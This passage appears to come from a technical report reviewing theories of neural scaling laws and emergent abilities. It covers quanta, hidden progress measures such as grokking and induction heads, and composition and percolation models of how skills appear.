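The relation between the exponents is easier to test, because it doesn't require identifying any quanta. According to the model, the data exponent should equal the parameter exponent divided by one plus the parameter exponent, so it should always be the smaller of the two. For Pythia, that predicts a data exponent of 0.077, but the loss curves within the training runs had exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to test the relation conclusively, though Hoffmann and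 colleagues' values fit it slightly better than they fit equal exponents. The corrected Hoffmann values no longer support the relation, because a parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, and the refitted one is 0.366.

### Finding quanta from gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to extract a list of quanta from a trained network using gradients. The gradient of the loss on one token gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed. If a network uses the same internal mechanisms to predict two tokens, mostly the same parameters should matter for both, and the two gradients should point in similar directions.

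The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 nats. They left out tokens the model could have predicted by copying a phrase earlier in the text, because these are very common and had clustered badly in early trials. They calculated the gradient for each token, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into groups (400, for example).

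Many of the groups had a clear theme. One group contained places where the next token continued a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one group contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after opening phrases such as "One day". In most groups, the token to predict was the same each time, usually for a consistent reason, but some had no clear theme.

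If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the frequency law. An exponent of 0.083 for the loss implies that group size falls with rank as a power law with slope −1.083. The measured slope for Pythia was about −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They also tested the method on a network trained on the parity problem, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, and got about −1.1. That error of 0.3, in the one network where they could check the method, is larger than the gap between the predicted and measured slopes for Pythia.

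An uncertainty of 0.2 around −1.24 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the parameters would cut the loss above the floor by about 3 per cent at the low end of this range and 26 per cent at the high end. The measurement is compatible with both the theory and very different scaling laws. The method also finds only skills the network already has, because it starts from tokens the network predicts well.

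### A version with exact solutions

In the original model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and the model doesn't explain how training gets from one state to the other. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) explains this transition for the parity problem. The output of its model is a sum of terms aₖ × bₖ × gₖ, one for each skill. The function gₖ already computes the right parity for subtask k and gives zero on all the others. Training only has to adjust aₖ and bₖ until their product reaches a target value S.

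Because the two numbers are multiplied together, the rate at which each one grows is proportional to the other. Growth is slow while both are small, then speeds up, and levels off near the target. After T training steps, the strength of skill k, Rₖ = aₖbₖ, is

Rₖ/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) e^(−2η pₖ S T))

where R₀ is the strength at the start and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Frequency and time appear only as the product pₖT, so a skill that is half as common follows the same S-shaped curve but takes twice as long.

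A real network doesn't start with the functions gₖ, so it has to discover which three bits matter. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by adding a constant to their model that slows learning. They trained a network on a single skill and found that the model matched it when slowed by a factor of 22. With that constant fixed, the formula predicted when a network trained on five skills would learn each of them. Frequencies in this experiment fell as k^−1.6, so the fifth skill was about 13 times rarer than the first, and the formula predicts that it takes about 13 times as long to learn. Similar calibrations on the first skill worked for the amount of data and the width of the network. The timing result also held for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models.

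The same model gives a scaling law for compute, which Nam and colleagues define as parameters times training steps. For a given amount of compute, it is best to train just long enough to learn the last skill that the network has room for. The number of steps needed is proportional to N^(α+1), where N is the number of parameters, so compute grows as N^(α+2) and the loss falls as compute^(−α/(α+2)). When α is small, steps and parameters grow almost in proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for language models is much the same, with tokens in place of steps.

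Nam and colleagues forecast when particular skills would emerge, but to do so they had to specify each skill as an explicit function and supply its frequency. They also had to assume that all the skills were equally hard and set the constant by observing one of them emerge. They could do all this for the parity problem because the researchers who designed it had chosen the skills and their frequencies.

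### Skills that affect one another

Both models treat skills as independent. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. If learning time were proportional to 1/pₖ, the rarer task would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

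They trace it to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill with a small gradient makes slow progress from the start. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. While the common skill still has a large gradient, it determines nearly all the signs and the rare skill makes little progress. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient shrinks and the rare skill determines the signs, so the network learns it at full speed. Adam, which both Michaud and Liu used in their parity experiments, behaves somewhere between the two.

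Liu and colleagues capture this in what they call the Resource model. Write uᵢ for the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, which starts at 1 and falls to 0. Then

rate at which uᵢ falls = η pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + W)

where η is an effective learning rate and W stands for effort that goes to no skill at all. (Liu and colleagues write N₀ for W.) As the network learns the common skills, the sum in the denominator shrinks and the remaining skills speed up. If W is zero, the time to learn a skill turns out to be proportional to its place on the list, k, rather than to k^(α+1). If W is large, the original 1/pₖ rule comes back.

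This helps to explain the mismatch in the 500-parity experiment. In the Resource model with α = 0.4, learning time grows as pₖ^−0.71 when W is zero and as pₖ^−1 when W is large. The measured exponent, −0.81, lies between them. The predicted exponent for loss against training steps also rises with W, from 0.29 to as much as 0.40, which is closer to the measured 0.45. For language, where α = 0.083, the exponent would rise only from 0.077 to 0.083.

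Liu and colleagues also found the Domino effect when one task depended on another. Such dependence is a bigger problem for forecasting because it can change the order in which a network learns skills as well as the timing. If a common skill requires a rare one, the network must learn the rare one first, however many examples of the common skill it sees. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that quanta may form a hierarchy of dependencies. A forecaster would then need to know which skills depend on which, in addition to how often each is useful.

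### A joint law for parameters and data

The original derivation treats parameters and data as two separate limits and doesn't cover the case where both matter. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed a formula for that case in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, which studies models trained repeatedly on a limited supply of text. The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for parameters and data, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the study's experiments, extra text lowered the loss more for large models.

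The quantization model gives a reason for this. A small network has no room for the rare skills in the extra text, whereas a large one does. Strictly, the number of quanta learned should be whichever is smaller, the number that fit in the parameters or the number with enough examples in the data. A formula that Xu and colleagues credit to a 2026 work by Michaud smooths out this rule:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

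Here U is the number of distinct training tokens, and A, B, E and α are constants to fit. Xu and colleagues added a fifth constant that controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other, and called the result SoftQ. They fitted the formulas to 20 combinations of model size and data, with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. They also fitted them to the runs with up to 300 million tokens, predicted the runs with 400 million, and tried the formulas on another group's data. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in nats:

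| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Predicting the 400-million-token runs | Another group's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta formula has one constant fewer than Chinchilla's and about half the error. But this is better evidence that parameters and data interact than that skills are discrete. Xu and colleagues point out that the separate results for parameters and data don't determine a unique joint formula, and that they chose the smoothing for convenience. *Skaling* takes the interaction between parameters and data from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law, which predates the quantization model, and it is also more accurate than Chinchilla's formula. On one large grid of training runs, its error was about a third of Chinchilla's when extrapolating to larger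 models and less than half when extrapolating to more data, though the two formulas had nearly equal error for the most distant extrapolations.

The fitted constants may also be inaccurate. In Xu and colleagues' fit, the loss of an ideal predictor is 0.31 nats, compared with 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The two fits used different text, but such a large difference suggests that runs as small as Xu and colleagues' can't determine this loss reliably. A joint law of this kind predicts how many quanta a run will learn, and hence its loss, but doesn't identify any of those quanta.

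### Naming the next skill

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text, but they did not try this on a language model. To predict which ability will appear next, a forecaster would need a list of skills, how frequently each is used and how hard each is to learn, and would have to get this information without looking inside a model that already has those skills.

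*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) generalizes the quantization model by letting each skill require a different number of parameters and training examples. A skill that appears once in a million tokens and takes 1,000 examples to learn needs a billion training tokens. One that appears ten times as often but takes 100,000 examples needs 10 billion, so the more common skill is learned later. Frequency gives the right order only if skills have roughly equal requirements, and nobody has measured these requirements for language. They may also depend on the design of the network. *Olmo Hybrid* uses its version of the model to argue that designs able to express more kinds of computation can scale better.

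*Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses percolation theory to explain why skill frequencies might follow a power law. But a power law describes the whole distribution, so explaining it doesn't show where a particular skill lies on it.

Three-digit addition shows why it is hard to predict when a network will learn a skill. Someone could count the sums written out in a training set, but adding numbers also helps to predict the totals on invoices and in financial tables, where there may be no plus sign. Some written sums are so common that a network could memorise them instead of adding. The count therefore depends on which cases one includes. Even with a good count, the resources needed to learn addition would be unknown until some network had learned it.

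A relative forecast needs less information. A developer who has seen one skill emerge and knows that a similar one is ten times rarer can use the model to estimate how much more scale the second will need. Suppose the first skill appeared in a network of 13 billion parameters. With α = 0.083, the second should need about 110 billion parameters and ten times the text. GPT-3's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so if data was the limit, even the 175-billion-parameter model would not have learned the second skill. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same text, an effect that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out.

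The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger models from other families did not. If skills are learned in order of frequency, this may be because PaLM's training text contained more examples of the necessary skills. Anyone with access to the training sets could check this by counting those examples, but they would first have to decide which parts of the text use those skills, and the tasks' names alone aren't enough to decide that.

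## Progress that the loss does not show

The quantization model describes the order in which networks learn skills, but not what happens while a network is learning one. In the 500-parity experiment, the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a long time and then fell almost to zero. Studies of small networks suggest that a skill builds up gradually during the flat stretch, rather than being found by luck at the end of it, and that the loss and the test score barely move until most of the skill's parts are in place. A progress measure is a quantity inside the network that improves before the loss does. If testers could track such measures in a large model, they might be able to predict an ability before it appears.

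### Why parity gives no partial credit

In a sparse parity problem, a network receives n random bits and has to classify the sum of k of them as odd or even, without being told which k. Suppose there are five bits and the first, third and fourth matter. The string 1 0 1 1 0 has three ones in those places, so the answer is odd. A network that has learned that the first and third bits matter, but has missed the fourth, adds 1 and 1 and answers "even". The fourth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so over many strings this network is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A network that uses all three correct bits plus one irrelevant bit also scores 50 per cent.

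Every wrong subset therefore looks equally bad, so accuracy doesn't show which guess to improve. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so 20 examples are nearly always enough to single out the right one. The hard part is the computation. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) cites a known lower bound for methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does. The number of steps these methods need grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. A learner could escape the bound by solving the examples as a system of linear equations, but only if every label is correct.

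### A weak signal that adds up

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on problems with n bits, of which k mattered, where n was 10, 20 or 30 and k was two, three or four. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. With a suitable learning rate, every kind of network solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, as in the lower bound, although the exponent was higher on larger problems.

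The gradient explains how this is possible. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity is the product of the k relevant bits. For a single neuron that is active when its inputs add up to zero or more, the gradient on a bit's weight depends on how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with the parity multiplied by that bit. Multiplying by a relevant bit cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. The neuron's activity depends on whether most bits are positive, which correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. The first step therefore changes the relevant weights slightly more than the others, while accuracy is still 50 per cent.

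The difference in gradient shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples to distinguish it from sampling noise. With 51 bits, the difference is about 50 times smaller when four bits matter than when two do, and detecting it takes about 2,500 times as many examples. A single small batch is too small to show the difference, but over many steps the relevant weights drift in a consistent direction while the others wander. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the wandering grows only as its square root. The loss starts to fall once the relevant weights outgrow all the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues measured progress by the furthest that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose during the plateau, faster than in a network trained on noise.

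The weights also grow faster as they get larger. In a simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three relevant weights that all start at 1, each one equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, in suitable units. It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. They proved that as the input gets longer, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49 per cent. Nam and colleagues' S-shaped learning curves come from the same kind of multiplication.

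### Ruling out luck

In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no run succeed almost immediately, as some would if the network tried subsets at random. Running many copies and keeping the first to finish would therefore save little time, whereas with random search it would save time in proportion to the number of copies. Widening the network should help a random search in the same way, because each neuron could try a different subset. The researchers tried widths of up to 3 million neurons and found that the time to a solution levelled off, with extra width mostly making very slow runs rarer.

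When learning parity, adding parameters beyond a modest size does not replace additional training steps. But GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition occurred between models trained on the same amount of text. The slow accumulation seen in parity therefore explains abrupt learning during a training run better than it explains a jump between models that differ only in size.

### Modular addition and grokking

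Theory shows where to look for progress on parity, but for most skills researchers first have to find out how the network performs them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

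Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. For inputs a and b and each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. This is largest when c is the right answer. The network adds five of these waves, each with a different w, and the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

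This gave the researchers two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five waves in the network's output. Excluded loss, which they measured on the training pairs, is the loss when they remove those waves and keep everything else. Training then divided into three phases:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs. The training loss and the excluded loss both fell.
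2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses were flat. But the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, because the network was coming to depend on the five waves even for pairs it had memorized.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss suddenly dropped. Weight decay, a pressure that shrinks parameters throughout training, was removing the memorized answers.

The trigonometric method was therefore largely in place before the test score moved.

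Grokking needs conditions that most pretraining lacks. The network must see the same examples enough times to reduce its training loss by memorizing them, and something must later favour the general solution. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an account in which a generalizing circuit displaces a memorizing one because it is more efficient under weight decay. Language models usually see most of their training text once, so they have no long period of near-perfect training scores and poor test scores. Developers who run short of text do repeat it, as Xu and colleagues did in their experiments.

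However, only the delay between improvement on the training data and improvement on the test data depends on repetition. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training.

### Carries before sums

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress in transformers that saw each example at most once. Their ten tasks were binary addition and multiplication, a majority vote among majorities, a scheduling problem, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and five graph problems, such as finding a shortest path. They searched for the best model size and training settings at each compute budget. The budgets extended past 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is about 20 million times less than GPT-3 needed to begin adding three-digit numbers.

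On six of the ten tasks, the best achievable loss clearly fell slowly at first and then quickly as compute increased. On four of these, including addition, it stayed roughly constant and then dropped to nearly zero. This was the loss on the answer tokens, a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the drop.

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers used to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to see what the networks had learned during the slow phase. They probed for the intermediate results of textbook algorithms. Some of these results became readable before the loss fell, and the researchers call them quiet features. They include the carry at early positions in addition and multiplication, the queue of points waiting to be visited in breadth-first search (a way of exploring a graph), and, in the largest-sum task, whether the previous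 number was negative. Other quantities, such as the running maximum in the largest-sum task, became readable only as the loss fell.

Binary addition shows why a useful feature can leave the loss unchanged. Each digit of the sum is the parity of the carry and one bit from each number. Beyond the first few digits, the carry is about as likely to be 1 as 0, so a network that has only two of these three bits predicts the digit little better than chance.

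Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the networks used these features. They altered the internal activity so that the probe could no longer read the feature, and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction:

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after a random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
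| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Previous number negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |

Removing the next bit of the first number made no difference in 16-bit addition but greatly harmed performance in 32-bit addition. Losses were very low before the removal, so these networks had already largely learned their tasks. The test is therefore good evidence that trained networks depend on the features, but weaker evidence that forming them early caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the transition, perhaps because the networks had switched to another representation.

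### Induction heads

The best-known case in language models involves attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head attends to a token whose record matches the current word, "Mrs", and copies that token.

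Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed this mechanism through the training of 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, then rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor the increase in in-context learning, because they have no earlier layer to hold the previous-token head.

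Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found the order in which the two parts form. In a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters, previous-token heads appeared in the third of five stages and induction heads in the fourth, and in-context learning then improved. Half of the mechanism therefore formed before the behaviour appeared. The transition makes a small bump in the average loss because repeated phrases are common. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic change to the same curve.

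"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tested whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. Changing the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer let one-layer models develop in-context learning and made deeper models develop it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is only correlational, and some of it comes from just 15 snapshots taken during training.

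Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt seems to need more than induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models and found induction heads at around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples illustrate, appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until training ended. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training.

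### Reading a plateau in advance

A flat curve is weak evidence that a network is learning nothing, but it is also weak evidence of hidden progress, since a one-layer transformer's in-context learning stays flat however long it trains. Telling the two apart requires knowing what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a fully formed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues, for example, had to find the five waves in the trained network before they could calculate either of their losses.

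Naidu and colleagues avoided this by taking their features from textbooks, but a network may not use the textbook method. Few people would have thought to probe for angles in a network learning to add. Hoogland and colleagues' measure doesn't require knowing the mechanism. It estimates how freely the weights can vary near their current values without raising the loss, and pauses in its curve mark the boundaries between stages. But the researchers still had to look inside the network to learn what happened in each stage.

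Even a good progress measure doesn't show when the transition will come. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to predict this. For parity, the difficulty depends mainly on n and k, which the experimenter chooses. Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for three-digit addition in ordinary text, and a small error in them would make a prediction very inaccurate. If the number of steps grows as n^k and n is 50, taking k to be three when it is four makes the estimate 50 times too low.

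Researchers have predicted the timing of induction heads more successfully, and without using a progress measure. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to training runs of models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

tokens seen when induction heads emerge ≈ 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here B is the number of text sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its values had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones, and the result held up when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds. Model size made no significant difference, so the formula forecasts when a skill appears during training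 rather than how large a model must be to have it. The formula also relies on observations of induction heads forming in many small runs, and there are no such observations to fit for an ability that no model has yet shown.

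## Composed skills, random graphs and percolation

Many tested abilities need several parts at once, as copying with an induction head does. A mathematical word problem, for example, requires a model to read the question, choose an operation and do the arithmetic. Two families of theory build on this observation to try to explain why abilities appear suddenly. Composition theories relate success on a combined task to success at its parts. Connectivity theories treat skills or facts as points in a network, where gradually adding links can suddenly connect most of the points. Both predict how far a threshold should move when the structure of the data changes.

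### Skills and the texts that need them

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume the scaling law for loss and ask what it implies about skills. They model language as a graph with skills on one side and pieces of text, each a paragraph to a few pages long, on the other. Each piece is linked to the k skills that a reader needs to understand it, and these skills are chosen at random.

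The theory also has to connect loss with understanding. In one of its examples, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Human readers know at once who feared violence. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that question. All of this is excess loss, the part above the floor in the scaling law, because none of it comes from the unpredictability of text. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on multiple-choice questions of this kind is within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess loss in next-token prediction.

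They have limited support for this assumption. They prove that a related question exists for every position in a text, but the question is artificial and asks which of two lists of words contains the next word. On the twelve multiple-choice benchmarks discussed earlier, the probability a model gave to the right answer poorly predicted its score, so performance on ordinary test questions may not follow the loss as closely as they assume.

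Even with the assumption, an average failure rate says little about any one skill, because the failures might all involve the same few skills. The random links limit how far this can go. Let θ be the share of texts on which the model fails, x the share of skills that are worst affected, and q the share of the failed texts' links that lead to those skills. In a large random graph, q can't exceed the value (above x) at which

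q log₂(q/x) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − x)) = H(θ)/(kθ)

where H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). The left side measures how improbable it is for a share q of the links to reach those skills when chance would send only x. The right side measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts, per link.

Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of texts and each text needs eight skills. The right side is then 0.59, and the worst fifth of skills can have at most 61 per cent of the failed texts' links. So at least 80 per cent of skills have a failure rate no higher than about 31 per cent. If each text needs 16 skills, that limit drops to 24 per cent. Arora and Goyal conclude that, for the same loss, training on more complex text should produce more skills.

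### From single skills to combinations

The same theorem covers combinations of skills. Suppose the texts are joined at random into pairs, and a pair counts as a failure if the model fails on either half. A model that fails on a share θ of the single texts then fails on at most 2θ of the pairs. Each pair of texts needs 2k skills, which can be treated as k random pairs of skills. If θ halves, the failure rate on paired texts is at most the original θ, so the theorem guarantees for pairs of skills what it previously guaranteed for single skills. In general, dividing the excess loss by t extends the guarantee from single skills to combinations of t skills.

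Arora and Goyal use the original Chinchilla exponents, under which ten times the parameters and ten times the text roughly halve the excess loss:

| Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Excess loss | Skills combined at the original level of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1 | 1 |
| 10× | 100× | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100× | 10,000× | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1/8 | 8 |

With the corrected exponents, each halving takes about seven times the parameters and text, or about 50 times the compute.

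If a language has 10,000 skills, there are 10³² possible lists of eight. A training set of 10 trillion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so a model that handles most combinations of eight must handle many it has never seen. This bears on the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" and that everything they do was already somewhere in the training text.

Arora and Goyal asked a chatbot for a couple of lines that used four skills, including simple physics and working out what a pronoun refers to. They report that chatbots can do this, but less well when the list includes harder or less common skills. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a benchmark, *Skill-Mix*, which draws k skills at random from a list and asks for a short text that uses all of them. They took GPT-4's reasonable performance with five skills as evidence that it had combined skills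 in ways it had not seen in training. But *Skill-Mix* tests whether a model can write such a text, while the theory concerns questions about texts that already exist. Testing the predicted doubling would also require several models whose excess loss is known.

The guaranteed improvement is too slow to account for GPT-3's jump in addition. By the corrected scaling law, excess loss falls by about a third between networks with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. It would have to fall by half to extend the guarantee from single skills to pairs. Over the same range, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent. The guarantee is a lower bound, so a faster rise doesn't contradict it. The loss on arithmetic may also have fallen faster than the average, and Arora and Goyal say that their theory can't predict how loss falls within a single topic.

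The calculation also depends on the floor, which nobody can determine from text alone. If the floor were 1.70 nats instead of 1.82, the two networks' excess losses would differ by only about 22 per cent.

### When every part has to work

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied how small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, combine properties. Each image showed a single shape that was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. The researchers trained the models on the large red circle and the three combinations that differed from it in one property, then asked them to generate the other four.

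By about the fourth pass through the data, the models drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but they coloured almost everything red, the most common colour in training. Around the 20th pass, they could draw blue shapes that differed from a training image in one property. The small blue triangle differs from every training image in at least two properties, and the models suddenly became able to draw it around the 40th pass.

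The score for an image was the product of three probabilities, for the right shape, colour and size. When the researchers averaged the three instead, progress on the small blue triangle looked smooth. The product has the same form as p^L in the measurement account, but Okawa and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the smooth average is the misleading curve, because an image with only two of the three properties is not a small blue triangle. In this experiment, the multiplication contributed less to the jump than the paper's title suggests. The models had learned shape and size well before colour, so the final rise in the score mainly followed the rise in colour accuracy.

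The paper also has a simple formula for combined skills. Suppose that at each training step a network has probability p of learning each of n skills, independently, and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all n by step t is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, this probability reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent at the following steps:

| Number of skills | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
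|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 69 | 230 |
| 4 | 83 | 183 | 364 |
| 16 | 200 | 315 | 501 |

With more skills, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes more training steps, about 300 for sixteen skills compared with about 220 for one. Okawa and colleagues describe the rise as sharper, and it does look sharper on a logarithmic axis because it starts much later. Training time increases about twentyfold during the rise with one skill, but only 2.5-fold with sixteen. Charts of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic axis for scale, so combining skills can produce the familiar flat line and steep climb even if each skill is learned at a steady rate.

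The experiments also tested how many examples a model needs. About ten images of a large blue circle were enough for it to learn to change colours, but learning to change shapes required more. Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to keep a model from learning to produce harmful images without removing every such image from the training set, as long as the number left is below the minimum needed for learning. Developers would have to know that minimum for each concept, and it differed even between colour and shape in these simple images.

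The formula's assumption of independence also fails in some data. In another experiment, the training images associated small size with triangles, and the models drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training with an added combination did not correct this. The order of learning held only partly in photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. The models learned one unseen combination before the ones they had trained on, probably because the photographs included more women than men.

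### How a giant component forms

Connectivity theories rely on a result about random graphs. Take n points and link each pair with the same small probability, so that each point has c links on average. Let γ be the share of points in the largest connected group. A point lies outside this group only if it has no link to any member. The chance that it has a link to one particular other point, and that this point belongs to the group, is cγ/n. The chance that this is true of none of the n points is about (1 − cγ/n)^n, which for large n is exp(−cγ). Therefore 1 − γ = exp(−cγ), or

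γ = 1 − exp(−cγ)

One solution is always γ = 0. For very small γ, the right side is about cγ, and it grows more slowly after that, so it can equal γ at a second point only if c is greater than 1. When c, the average number of links per point, is below 1, the graph consists of small fragments, but when c is above 1, one group contains a fixed share of all the points, however large the graph is. The value c = 1 is the percolation threshold for this kind of graph.

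The last column of the table gives γ⁴, the chance that four points chosen at random all belong to the giant group:

| Average links per point, c | Share in the giant group, γ | Four random points all in it, γ⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Even here, γ rises continuously from zero, starting at c = 1. Success on a task that needs several points from the group stays near zero somewhat longer.

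### Levels of skill and plateaus

Arora and Goyal's theory has no threshold of this kind, as Nayak and Varshney (2024) point out in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*. Nayak and Varshney obtain one by also assuming that composition is transitive, so a model that learns from the training text how to combine skills A and B, and B and C, can also combine A and C. The model can then combine any skills that have a path between them, and the giant component determines how many it can combine. Accuracy on a task that needs m skills is at least γ^m.

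In Nayak and Varshney's model, a network learns concepts from texts and builds skills from concepts. It learns a concept from a text once it has learned all the others in that text, and this may leave another text with just one unlearned concept. Engineers use the same procedure to recover missing bits in damaged messages. Nayak and Varshney use its mathematics to derive a rule that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found.

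Skills come in levels, and an advanced skill requires several skills from the level below. Two skills at the same level are linked only after they have occurred together through enough different pairs of concepts. One of the paper's illustrations has 100 levels with 1,000 skills each, and the number of pairs needed for a link rises from about 1 at the bottom to about 1,100 at the top. Each level therefore has its own threshold, and higher levels reach theirs in larger models. If a share q_l of a benchmark's questions needs m skills from level l, overall accuracy is at least the sum of q_l × γ_l^m over all levels.

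The shape of the curve then depends on the mix of questions. Accuracy rises in a single steep step if the questions all come from one level, and more smoothly if they are spread around one level. If they form separate clusters, as in another illustration with clusters around levels 20, 60 and 95, accuracy rises several times with plateaus in between.

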